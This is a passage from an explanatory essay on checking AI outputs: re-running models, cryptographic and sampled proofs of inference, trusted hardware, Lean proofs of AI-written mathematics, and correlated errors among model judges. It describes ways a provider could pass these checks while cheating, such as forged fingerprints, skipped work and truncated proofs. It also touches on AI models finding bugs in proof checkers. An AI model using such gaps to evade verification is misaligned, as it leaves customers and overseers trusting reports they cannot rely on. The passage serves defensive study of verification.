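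The service can also send compressed samples of the model's internal values, called fingerprints. Fingerprints from two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization. But fingerprints show only that the right model processed the text. An employee could type "low risk", run the right model over those words and supply valid fingerprints for a rating that the model never gave.

### What the check costs, and what it has found

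Checking a finished text takes less GPU time than generating it. During generation, a model has to finish each token before starting the next, which leaves much of the GPU's computing power idle. The verifier already has the whole text and can process every position at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at 3 to 5 times, while Gond and colleagues put it at 10 to 100 times.

Either way, the saving applies only to the text that the model wrote. If the service processed 50 pages of accounts to produce one paragraph, the verifier must process the same 50 pages, and its bill will be close to the original one. The method saves money mainly when a short question gets a long answer, but supplier ratings usually involve long inputs and short answers.

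Many companies host Kimi K2, whose weights its developer, Moonshot AI, has published. Karvonen and colleagues report that when Moonshot compared these vendors with a reference version in 2025, some reached only 61–72% similarity on coarse statistics about how the model called tools. The comparison doesn't reveal the cause. A vendor may have quantized the weights to save money, or made an honest mistake, as Anthropic did in 2025, when a serving fault went unnoticed for weeks. Either way, a customer who receives a worse model is harmed. Customers of open-weight models can spot-check a vendor without its help by sending queries at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect, and replaying the answers on a trusted copy.

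### When several steps can vary

A real supplier-risk service would probably do more than call one model. It might search the news, select passages, ask a model to assess them and look up a live credit score, and each step can vary between honest runs. So a verifier has to decide how much two results can differ before it rejects one.

Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested this decision on a small question-answering pipeline with a model call, a retrieval step and a random number drawn from a website. The operator of each step publishes fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. A challenger re-runs the step several times, measures each new result's distance from the claimed one, and accepts the claim if the median distance is below a threshold. For the model's answers, the distance was measured between embeddings, which are lists of numbers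 that represent a text's meaning. The challenger can't draw the website's number again, so it reuses the recorded value. This confirms that the later steps fit the record, but not that the website supplied the number.

Alimoğlu first set the threshold at 0.608, the value that best separated repeated answers to one question from answers to different questions. On new questions it made only two errors in 150 comparisons. It was almost useless against a confident false answer to the right question:

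| Claimed answer | Correct verdicts: fixed threshold | Correct verdicts: threshold set for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Copied from another question | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| False answer to the right question | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False answer designed to beat the case-by-case threshold | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Honest re-runs were typically only 0.088 apart, so a threshold of 0.608 left plenty of room for false answers to pass. One false answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles but was only 0.115 from the true one, because both texts were about the same battles. More re-runs didn't help, because they measure the distance more precisely but don't raise it above the threshold.

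The last column uses a threshold calculated from the re-runs, equal to the average distance between them plus one standard deviation, so steps that vary less get a stricter threshold. The rule needed all five re-runs, since with three it rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. The best single threshold that rejected no honest answers caught 9 of the 29 false ones, and Alimoğlu could find it only by looking at the results of the attacks. Neither rule caught the reversed battles.

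These samples are small and come from one pipeline, but text similarity is a poor measure of agreement in other pipelines too. A firm that only needs to know whether a supplier is high-risk can compare the ratings directly, so that a reversal counts as the largest possible difference instead of a small one. Even so, five re-runs of a $1.50 rating cost $7.50, almost as much as the $8 that a firm expects to lose by inheriting it.

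### Proofs that don't require the weights

A closed model's customer can't re-run it because, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, the customer lacks the weights, hidden instructions and sampling seed. The provider must therefore supply the evidence.

For a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short fingerprint that it cannot later match to other weights. For each answer, it then expresses the model's computation as equations over whole numbers and proves that they all hold. Unlike a formal proof of an answer's content, this proof shows only how the provider computed the answer.

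Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual way of proving such sums, the sumcheck protocol. It reduces a claim about the sum of 2^*n* terms to *n* short rounds, so a billion terms need about 30. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the prover replies with a simple polynomial that must fit the previous reply. A prover who starts from a false total has almost no chance of keeping the replies consistent to the end. Checking is quick, but the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the model, using arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for.

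In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 986 seconds to prepare commitments for a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. The estimate is based on a separate proof for every token, but one zkLLM pass covered 2,048 tokens, and newer systems prove a whole answer at once.

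By late 2026 the delay had fallen to minutes or less, even for larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core and did not require the weights. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Per parameter and token, Sable was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

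Sable's proofs are large, at about 135 megabytes for that sequence, and each one reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose secret weights, so Sable suits open models. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced it in November as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that the model produced each response. According to Solberg, it handles a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion parameters per token. One GPU proves about 111 tokens a second, and a proof is about 19 megabytes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times.

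A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the stopping rule and any random sampling. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the top choice after a window of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. A provider could cut a reply short and still obtain a valid proof of the shorter version. Checking one token might be enough for a one-word rating, but a supplier's accounts would not fit in the 1,024-token window.

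Both systems also prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Sable's version chose the same top token as the original 32-billion-parameter model at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, its whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. FlashProve's top token differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Song's main objection to such systems is that customers normally receive answers from the original version, which the proof doesn't cover. A provider can avoid this by serving the whole-number version to everyone, but it must then give up its existing engine and measure the error rate again.

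Other speed claims are harder to assess. Xia and colleagues list a company, Attestable, that reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company had not said by mid-August which proof system it used, so outsiders could not judge whether a false proof might pass. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a coding assistant's entire run in 99.74 seconds and verified it in 0.28. Its published per-token figure is for GPT-2, a 2019 model far smaller than the ones current agents use.

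### Sampled proofs and trusted hardware

A provider can prove much less if the verifier uses random checks to look for cheating. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to every value inside the network. The verifier picks one output at random, recalculates it from the values that feed into it, then picks one of those values and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Following a whole path works better than testing scattered points, because a substitute model's errors tend to appear only in the later layers.

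This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The method is meant to catch a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, so a lightly quantized version might go undetected. Its security also rests partly on experiments in which the researchers tried several ways of forging the internal values. None worked, but a cleverer forgery might.

Song applies sampling to the original model as providers run it, so it doesn't need the whole-number version. If a share *σ* of the computation is bad, *k* random checks expose it with probability 1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*, the same formula as for finding bad ratings in a random sample. A proof needs hundreds of checks because a dishonest provider could secretly retry until it got a lucky draw. At the default setting of *σ* = 0.5, a proof contains 315 checks, and a provider that skips just under half of the work on every answer can still pass.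 Lowering *σ* to 0.1 takes 2,073 checks, 6.6 times as many. Proofs can also be slow even with fewer checks. With 153 checks, a proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

With trusted hardware, the chip runs the model in an isolated area and signs a statement of which code it ran, so no mathematical proof of the computation is needed. This is fast and already available, but the customer must trust the chip maker's secret keys and software, and the chip's resistance to tampering. Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze. This exclusion matters because the provider, whose honesty is in question, usually has physical access to the chip.

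| Method | Extra work for the provider | Work for the verifier | Verifier needs the weights? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | None | One pass over prompt and answer | Yes, with the prompt and seed | The honest runs used for the threshold are representative |
| Full cryptographic proof (Sable, 32 billion parameters) | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds on one processor core | No | The cryptography is sound, and customers get the whole-number version |
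| Sampled proof (random paths) | Milliseconds | Recalculating a few values | No | A substitute model leaves errors along most paths |
| Trusted hardware | Little | Checking a signature | No | The chip and its maker are trustworthy |

For the supplier-risk service, proving every rating would be too expensive for one firm. If computing accounted for the whole $1.50 price, a proof at Sable's overhead would cost about $62 to $75. If a cheaper substitute model raised the error rate from 2% to 5%, the firm would lose an extra $12 per rating, far less than the price of a proof. It would do better to demand proofs for a few randomly chosen ratings. A service that always used the substitute would fail the first check if it had to commit to its answers before learning which ones the firm would pick.

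### Signatures and chains of services

Signing an output takes far less computation than proving how a model produced it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes giving every AI agent a certificate that names its model and contains a fingerprint of all the tools it may use. If the agent gains a tool, the fingerprint no longer matches and somebody must authorise the agent again. Agents also sign a record of each exchange, and every record includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old record breaks the chain. Verification takes about 97 microseconds.

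Signed records stop a service from denying that it issued a rating or quietly altering it later, but they don't show that the service used the model it claims. Song calls a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect."

The difficulty grows when a conclusion passes through several services. Suppose one service extracts figures from a supplier's accounts, a second summarises them and a third rates the supplier from the summary. Only the first and third provide proofs of inference. The third service's proof then establishes only that the stated model returns "low risk" when given this summary. The second service could have used any model or invented the summary, so the firm cannot verify that the rating is based on the accounts. Zhou proves that, in general, one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain breaks end-to-end verification for every agent after it.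 If all three services sign their records, an investigator can still find out later what each one passed on.

Where proofs take too much computation, a verifier can replay some of an agent's work. Replay is more informative for some models than others. In Zhou's tests of nine models from seven providers, the repeatability of outputs varied by a factor of 5.8, so Zhou recommends putting the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain. An agent can pass every replay and still have cheated. If *n* replays all pass, the bound on how far the agent departs from its declared model is 1 − *α*^(1/*n*), where *α* is the accepted risk of being wrong. With *α* at 5%, lowering the bound to 2% takes 149 replays, all of which must pass.

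A chain also starts with source data, often a company's accounts or a news page. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) discusses *oracles*, systems that can guarantee that a program fetched its data from a named source. In the paper's example, an oracle can confirm that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. If a supplier files false accounts, the rating can be wrong even when every signature and proof in the chain is valid.

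Even if the accounts are true, the model can misread them. A service that runs a model with a 2% error rate, as claimed, will pass every check described here and still issue 200 wrong ratings a month.

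## Accepting conclusions that come with checkable evidence

To catch the wrong ratings that an honestly run model still produces, a firm needs evidence about the answer itself. For some questions, this evidence is easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,633 by dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, takes 24 divisions, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication.

The gap can be far larger in *3-SAT*, a standard problem in computer science. It consists of a list of conditions on some on-off switches. Each condition names three switch positions, at least one of which must hold, and the question is whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Suppose a service proposes A on, B off, C off and D on:

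| Condition | Met by |
|---|---|
| A off, B off or C on | B off |
| A on, B on or D off | A on |
| A off, C on or D on | D on |
| B on, C off or D off | C off |

Four switches have only 16 settings, so a person could try them all. Fifty switches have about 1.1 quadrillion settings, but testing one proposed setting still takes a single pass through the list.

A "no" is harder to support because the service has to rule out every setting, and the proof can be enormously long. Supplier ratings have a similar imbalance. One bankruptcy filing can justify "high risk", but no single document can establish "low risk", which means that nothing serious is wrong.

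### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

Computer scientists used this gap long before language models. A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with each answer, and a separate, simpler program checks the certificate. Suppose an organiser wants to divide companies between two panels so that no two rivals share one. If this is possible, the algorithm returns the two panels, and the checker confirms that no pair on the list of rivals is on the same panel. If it is impossible, the algorithm returns a ring containing an odd number of companies, each a rival of the next. Companies around the ring would have to alternate between the panels, which is impossible with an odd number. A bug in the main program may stop it from producing a certificate, but a correct checker will reject any false answer.

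In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to software from strangers and called the method *proof-carrying code*. The computer that will run a program, the host, publishes a safety policy, for example that programs may read only their own part of memory. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the host checks the proof before running the program. The supplier does the harder work of constructing the proof, and the check doesn't depend on who the supplier is.

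It matters that the host writes the policy, because a supplier who chose it could prove something true but useless. With the AI-written proofs of 2026, the same company often supplies both the proof and the formal statement being proved.

### What it costs to check a proof

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proof, no matter how an AI system found it. Users can also export the proof and check it with other software, as de Moura points out in *Lean* (2026).

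In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes checking it. The proof has 175,187 files and takes up 62 gigabytes once exported and unpacked. The fastest checker accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. If one thread costs 5 cents an hour, those runs cost about 17 cents and $1.85. Because a Lean file can assume what it should prove, Sutherland also listed the proof's axioms and found only Lean's three standard ones.

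Checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to try. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several separately written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Lean's own kernel and three other checkers accepted the Riemann proof. A consumer that distrusts one checker can therefore run another for a dollar or two instead of looking for a second proof.

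Checking some proofs takes a larger machine than a consumer is likely to own. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, says that Anthropic asked the blogger to look at 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. The blogger had also isolated the code from the rest of the computer, since AI-written code could in principle delete files.

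Finding a proof usually costs much more than checking one. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result in its October release at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) prices that very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372. The cost of finding proofs also includes the failed attempts, which someone checking a proof doesn't pay for. If those cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost nearly eleven times the estimate.

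Translating the argument into Lean also takes the supplier time. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and another 17 to formalise and check it.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts on those 372 problems, and about 45% came with Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning in the release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

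OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Xena, none of the three had Lean code, so OpenAI had released them without a formal check that could have caught the error.

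The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how much Lean helps, because they all came from one error. Since 55% of the papers have no Lean code, an error that struck at random would probably fall among them. The better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean does not compile a proof with a wrong sign in a necessary step. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

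Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. A reader who relies on the main result because the paper has Lean code is trusting a result that the code does not check.

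### When the formal statement differs from the claim

Even code that seems to state the right theorem may state a different one. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is well-formed, but no proof of it will compile.

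Trying to prove a statement tends to expose a mistake that makes it false, but a mistake that makes it too weak is more dangerous because the proof still succeeds. For example, if a slip limited a theorem to exponents both above 5 and below 4, a proof would pass every checker but cover no cases.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a few lines long and uses the definition in Mathlib, Lean's expert-reviewed library. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, is much harder to read because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that it had been proved. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.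 This is a good argument that the definitions contain no careless mistakes, but the statement could still be true and slightly too weak.

### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Trying every setting of the *n* true/false variables in a 3-SAT problem takes 2^*n* attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. More precisely, they proposed that for some constant *δ* above 0, no algorithm solves every case in 2^(*δn*) steps. More than 800 papers relied on this hypothesis or a stronger one.

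In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with a faster algorithm. Both papers give a running time of 2^O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*), where O hides a constant factor. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, so for large enough *n* the running time falls below 2^(*δn*), however small *δ* is.

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The paper's provenance statement describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day. The two companies therefore seem to have reached the result separately, but their errors could still be correlated. The models may have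 learnt from the same papers, and the identical running times would be consistent with the algorithms being versions of the same idea.

Having two derivations did not prevent a gap in the formal proofs, because both left out the same step. Both papers state running times for an ordinary computer, while both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine. Carlos Toledo, who independently replicates such proofs, pointed out that neither company had formalised the step between the two. In November Toledo reported machine checks that closed most of the gap, though some connecting steps remained in prose.

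The second derivation was more useful where the two differed. OpenAI's Lean proof still refutes the hypothesis, but it gives a slightly slower running time than the theorem in OpenAI's paper, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. Anthropic's Lean proof covers Anthropic's main theorem, so it supports the faster time for 3-SAT. OpenAI's algorithm, though, also handles conditions that name more than three switches.

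A second formal proof adds little confidence that the first one's steps are valid, but it can test whether the theorem was stated correctly. Each company had to define 3-SAT and running time in Lean, and an error in one company's definitions might well be absent from the other's. This check matters more when the original review was not independent. According to Anthropic's paper, instances of the same models that wrote its Lean proof also reviewed it, and AI models compared the proof with the printed version.

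If a reader doubts only whether the formal statement matches the intended result, reading the statement takes less work than finding another proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker running time.

Szeider also calculated how large a problem must be before OpenAI's algorithm helps. The version with the announced running time tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. A firm that wants faster scheduling software would gain nothing from it, although the theorem is true. A second derivation could help such a firm if it produced a faster algorithm for problems of realistic size. It could also give a simpler argument that is easier to understand and build on.

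### Evidence weaker than a formal proof

Most conclusions outside mathematics and software have no formal proof. Other kinds of evidence are easier to supply but let more errors through:

| Evidence | What a consumer can check | Cost of checking | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step leading to the formal statement | Minutes to hours of computing, plus reading the statement | A statement that doesn't match the claim |
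| Test suite | Results on the tested inputs | Usually one automated run | Faults on untested inputs; wrong expected results |
| Replication package | Whether the data and code produce the reported figures | One run, plus setting up the software | Bad data; a mistaken method |
| Source citations | Whether each source exists and supports the claim | Seconds to find a source, minutes to read it | False sources; evidence left out |
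| Written explanation | Whether the reasoning is consistent and plausible | A reader's time, often an expert's | Convincing false steps |

De Moura illustrates the difference between tests and proof with an AI system that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input. Tests can rarely cover nearly that many. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so a million tests cover one in 18 trillion. Well-chosen tests find far more faults than that fraction suggests, but the supplier often chooses them. If one model writes both the program and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, so that the tests miss the error. A consumer can reduce this risk by adding its own tests that the supplier has not seen.

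A replication package contains the data, code and instructions behind a result. Running it, like re-running a model, repeats any mistake in the method. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction to a well-known result in automated materials discovery. Some of the "novel" compounds were new to a prediction platform but already known to science, and one had leaked in from the training data. A rerun could have reproduced the original list exactly without revealing either problem.

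Citations let a consumer catch the crudest errors quickly. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that fabricated citations have appeared even in papers accepted at leading venues, and searching for each title would expose many of them. Checking whether a real source supports the claim takes longer, because someone has to read the passage and enough of the surrounding text to understand it. Even then, the source may be wrong, or the service may have left out another source that contradicts it.

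Written explanations are the weakest evidence here because a false one can be as fluent as a true one. A language model may also give reasons that played no part in producing its answer. Even careful experts miss errors. According to Novaknown, László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in the argument. Making an explanation usable can also take a lot of work. Novaknown cites a report in *Science* that the first version of OpenAI's Exponential Time Hypothesis paper was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

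### What to ask the service to supply

A consumer should settle the exact claim before it asks for evidence, just as the host in proof-carrying code writes the policy. "Low risk" is too vague to check. The 200 firms could instead define a low-risk supplier as one whose latest audited accounts show debts below 70% of assets, and which has no insolvency filing or unpaid court judgment in the public registers. For each rating, the firms could then ask for:

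- every figure the service used, with the page, the quoted line and the unit;
- the calculation, in a form that a computer can run;
- the registers the service searched, with the search terms and dates, including searches that found nothing;
- any conclusions from other systems that the rating depends on;
- a note of what the evidence does not cover, and of whether a person or a model compared it with the claim.

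Suppose the service makes the earlier mistake with units and reads debts of $40 million as $40,000, for a supplier with assets of $50 million. The correct ratio of debts to assets is 80%, which makes the supplier high-risk, but the service calculates 0.08%. An employee who sees the quoted line and its unit can notice the mistake without working out the whole rating.

If that employee takes a minute and costs $30 an hour, the check costs 50 cents. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct ratings and settling each flag still costs $20, it pays for itself by catching about 9% of wrong ratings, whereas the earlier $1.50 check had to catch about 27%. A check that caught 40% would gain the firm $2.34 per rating.

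For a mathematical conclusion, a consumer should ask for an exported proof, a list of its axioms and a short formal statement built from definitions in a trusted library. This request is no longer unusual. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. The supplier should also state where the proof and the claim differ. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in a published note that its paper gives a sharper time bound than its Lean proof. Anthropic warned that no machine had checked its formal statement against its paper, and kept the statement short so that readers could check it themselves.

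A firm that checks all the evidence listed for a supplier rating will still not find a lawsuit in a register that the rating service never searched. To find the lawsuit, the firm has to look for evidence the service did not use.

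## Re-deriving the answer with other models

A second derivation catches an error only if it is correct where the first was wrong. Software engineers once expected that working separately would ensure this. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs every version, and the majority output is used. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never fail on the same input.

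*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the failures clustered, and on some inputs eight of the 27 versions failed.

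*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives average failure rates of 0.0007 for one version of a program and 0.00004 for three versions voting, a reduction of about 17-fold. If the versions had failed independently, the voting rate would have been at most about 0.0000015, a reduction of more than 450-fold. Critics blamed the lack of independence on the way the students had developed the programs, but a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs and a different development method also found that failures were not independent.

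The versions that failed together often had different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the program. Some inputs were hard to handle correctly, and programmers got them wrong in different ways. Two AI systems can likewise fail on the same supplier without sharing a flaw.

Developers used to reserve N-version programming mostly for safety-critical systems, because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. The lower cost also makes it practical to re-derive a supplier rating, but the firm still has to find out how often the two derivations fail together.

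### The procedure

A firm that wants to re-derive a rating can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the exact question and the form of the answer, including units, dates and rounding. In an earlier trial of the radar problem, some versions seemed to fail only because they had done the same arithmetic in a different order. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers.
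2. Ask for the figures behind the verdict as well as the verdict. Two wrong high-or-low ratings always match. Suppose a supplier's debts are 80% of its assets. One system misreads a unit and reports 0.08%, while another misses a loan and reports 65%. Both say "low risk", but the figures show that at least one of them is mistaken.
3. Hide the first answer from the second system, along with any notes or summaries that the originating model wrote.
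4. Change the model family, the method and the evidence. For example, a model from another company could extract the figures and leave the arithmetic to a program, or work from payment records and court registers instead of the accounts.
5. Compare the answers by a rule chosen in advance, such as the same rating and debt ratios within one percentage point of each other.

The fourth step determines how much weight an agreement should carry. Researchers have often measured the effect of changing the model, but much less often the effect of changing the evidence. In the experiments below, the models being compared all worked from the same material.

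### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong option. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions on HELM, a public leaderboard, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

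More accurate models agreed more. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while sharing a developer added only 2.2. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer or architecture mattered more than accuracy. Models from different companies can also be connected. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

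Accurate models can agree when they are wrong because of the questions themselves. The questions they still miss may be those with one especially plausible wrong option. Some may have a mistake in the answer key, so every good model is marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The statistic also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong together, so a firm cannot use it to work out how many errors will get past a check.

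When Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key, weaker models scored too high because mistakes they shared with the strong model counted as correct. A firm that estimates an AI service's error rate by comparing its answers with a better model's is likely to underestimate it.

### The effective number of votes

If nine models check a rating, a firm may want to know how many independent opinions it has bought. Suppose the errors of *k* judges are equally variable and every pair has correlation *φ*. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)/*k* times the variance for one judge. With *n* independent judges, the factor would be 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

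*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Each model, acting as a judge, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five such judges would be equivalent to 1.95 votes and a hundred to 2.52. However many judges were added, the total would stay below 1/0.391, or about 2.56.

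The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best judge 71.8%. Kohli calculated that judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if they had erred independently. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

Many of these sentence pairs have no clear answer. At least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, so some of the models' "errors" were defensible readings. On those 179 pairs, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, so ambiguity explains some, but not most, of the correlation.

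Asking the same model again adds the least new information. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found that ten copies of one small model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies were worth hardly more. Mixing four model families raised the value of ten agents to about 2.2. Copies added so little partly because of training on people's preferences between answers, which raised the error correlation between copies of one model from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which probably raised all these correlations.

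A model's agreement with itself can be misleading. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which students put each question to a model 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Changing the prompt has mixed effects. Begin and colleagues gave each copy a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Kohli reworded the question and reversed the order of the labels, but this had almost no effect. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

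Changing the model family helps, but less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation of their errors is *ρ*, the rate is

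*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The checkers were small classifiers that used a model's internal values to classify claims as true or false. Pairing checkers from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, shared errors did not fall.

Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than model family when choosing a checker, but that may not hold for accurate systems. Their checkers were wrong on roughly a fifth of claims, so the first term of the formula, which doesn't depend on correlation, made up about half of the shared errors. If two supplier-rating models are each wrong 2% of the time, that term contributes only 4 shared errors in 10,000 ratings. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut shared errors by more than a quarter,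 from about 75 to 55. As models become more accurate, using a checker from a different family removes a larger share of the shared errors, as long as it does lower the correlation.

### When every model is wrong

Voting cannot produce a right answer that no model in the group gave. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this fact to bound the accuracy of any method that returns one of the models' answers, such as a vote or a router that picks a model for each question. Its accuracy is at most one minus the *all-wrong rate*, the share of questions that every model in the group gets wrong.

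Josef Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on the same problem in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. This happened on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted, or 5.2%. A perfect method of choosing among the models' answers would therefore have scored 94.8%, 11.2 points above the best single model's 83.6%. With only 17 such problems, the true all-wrong rate could be from about 3% to 8%.

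Pairwise correlations don't determine this rate, as a small example shows. Two groups of three models each answer the same four yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
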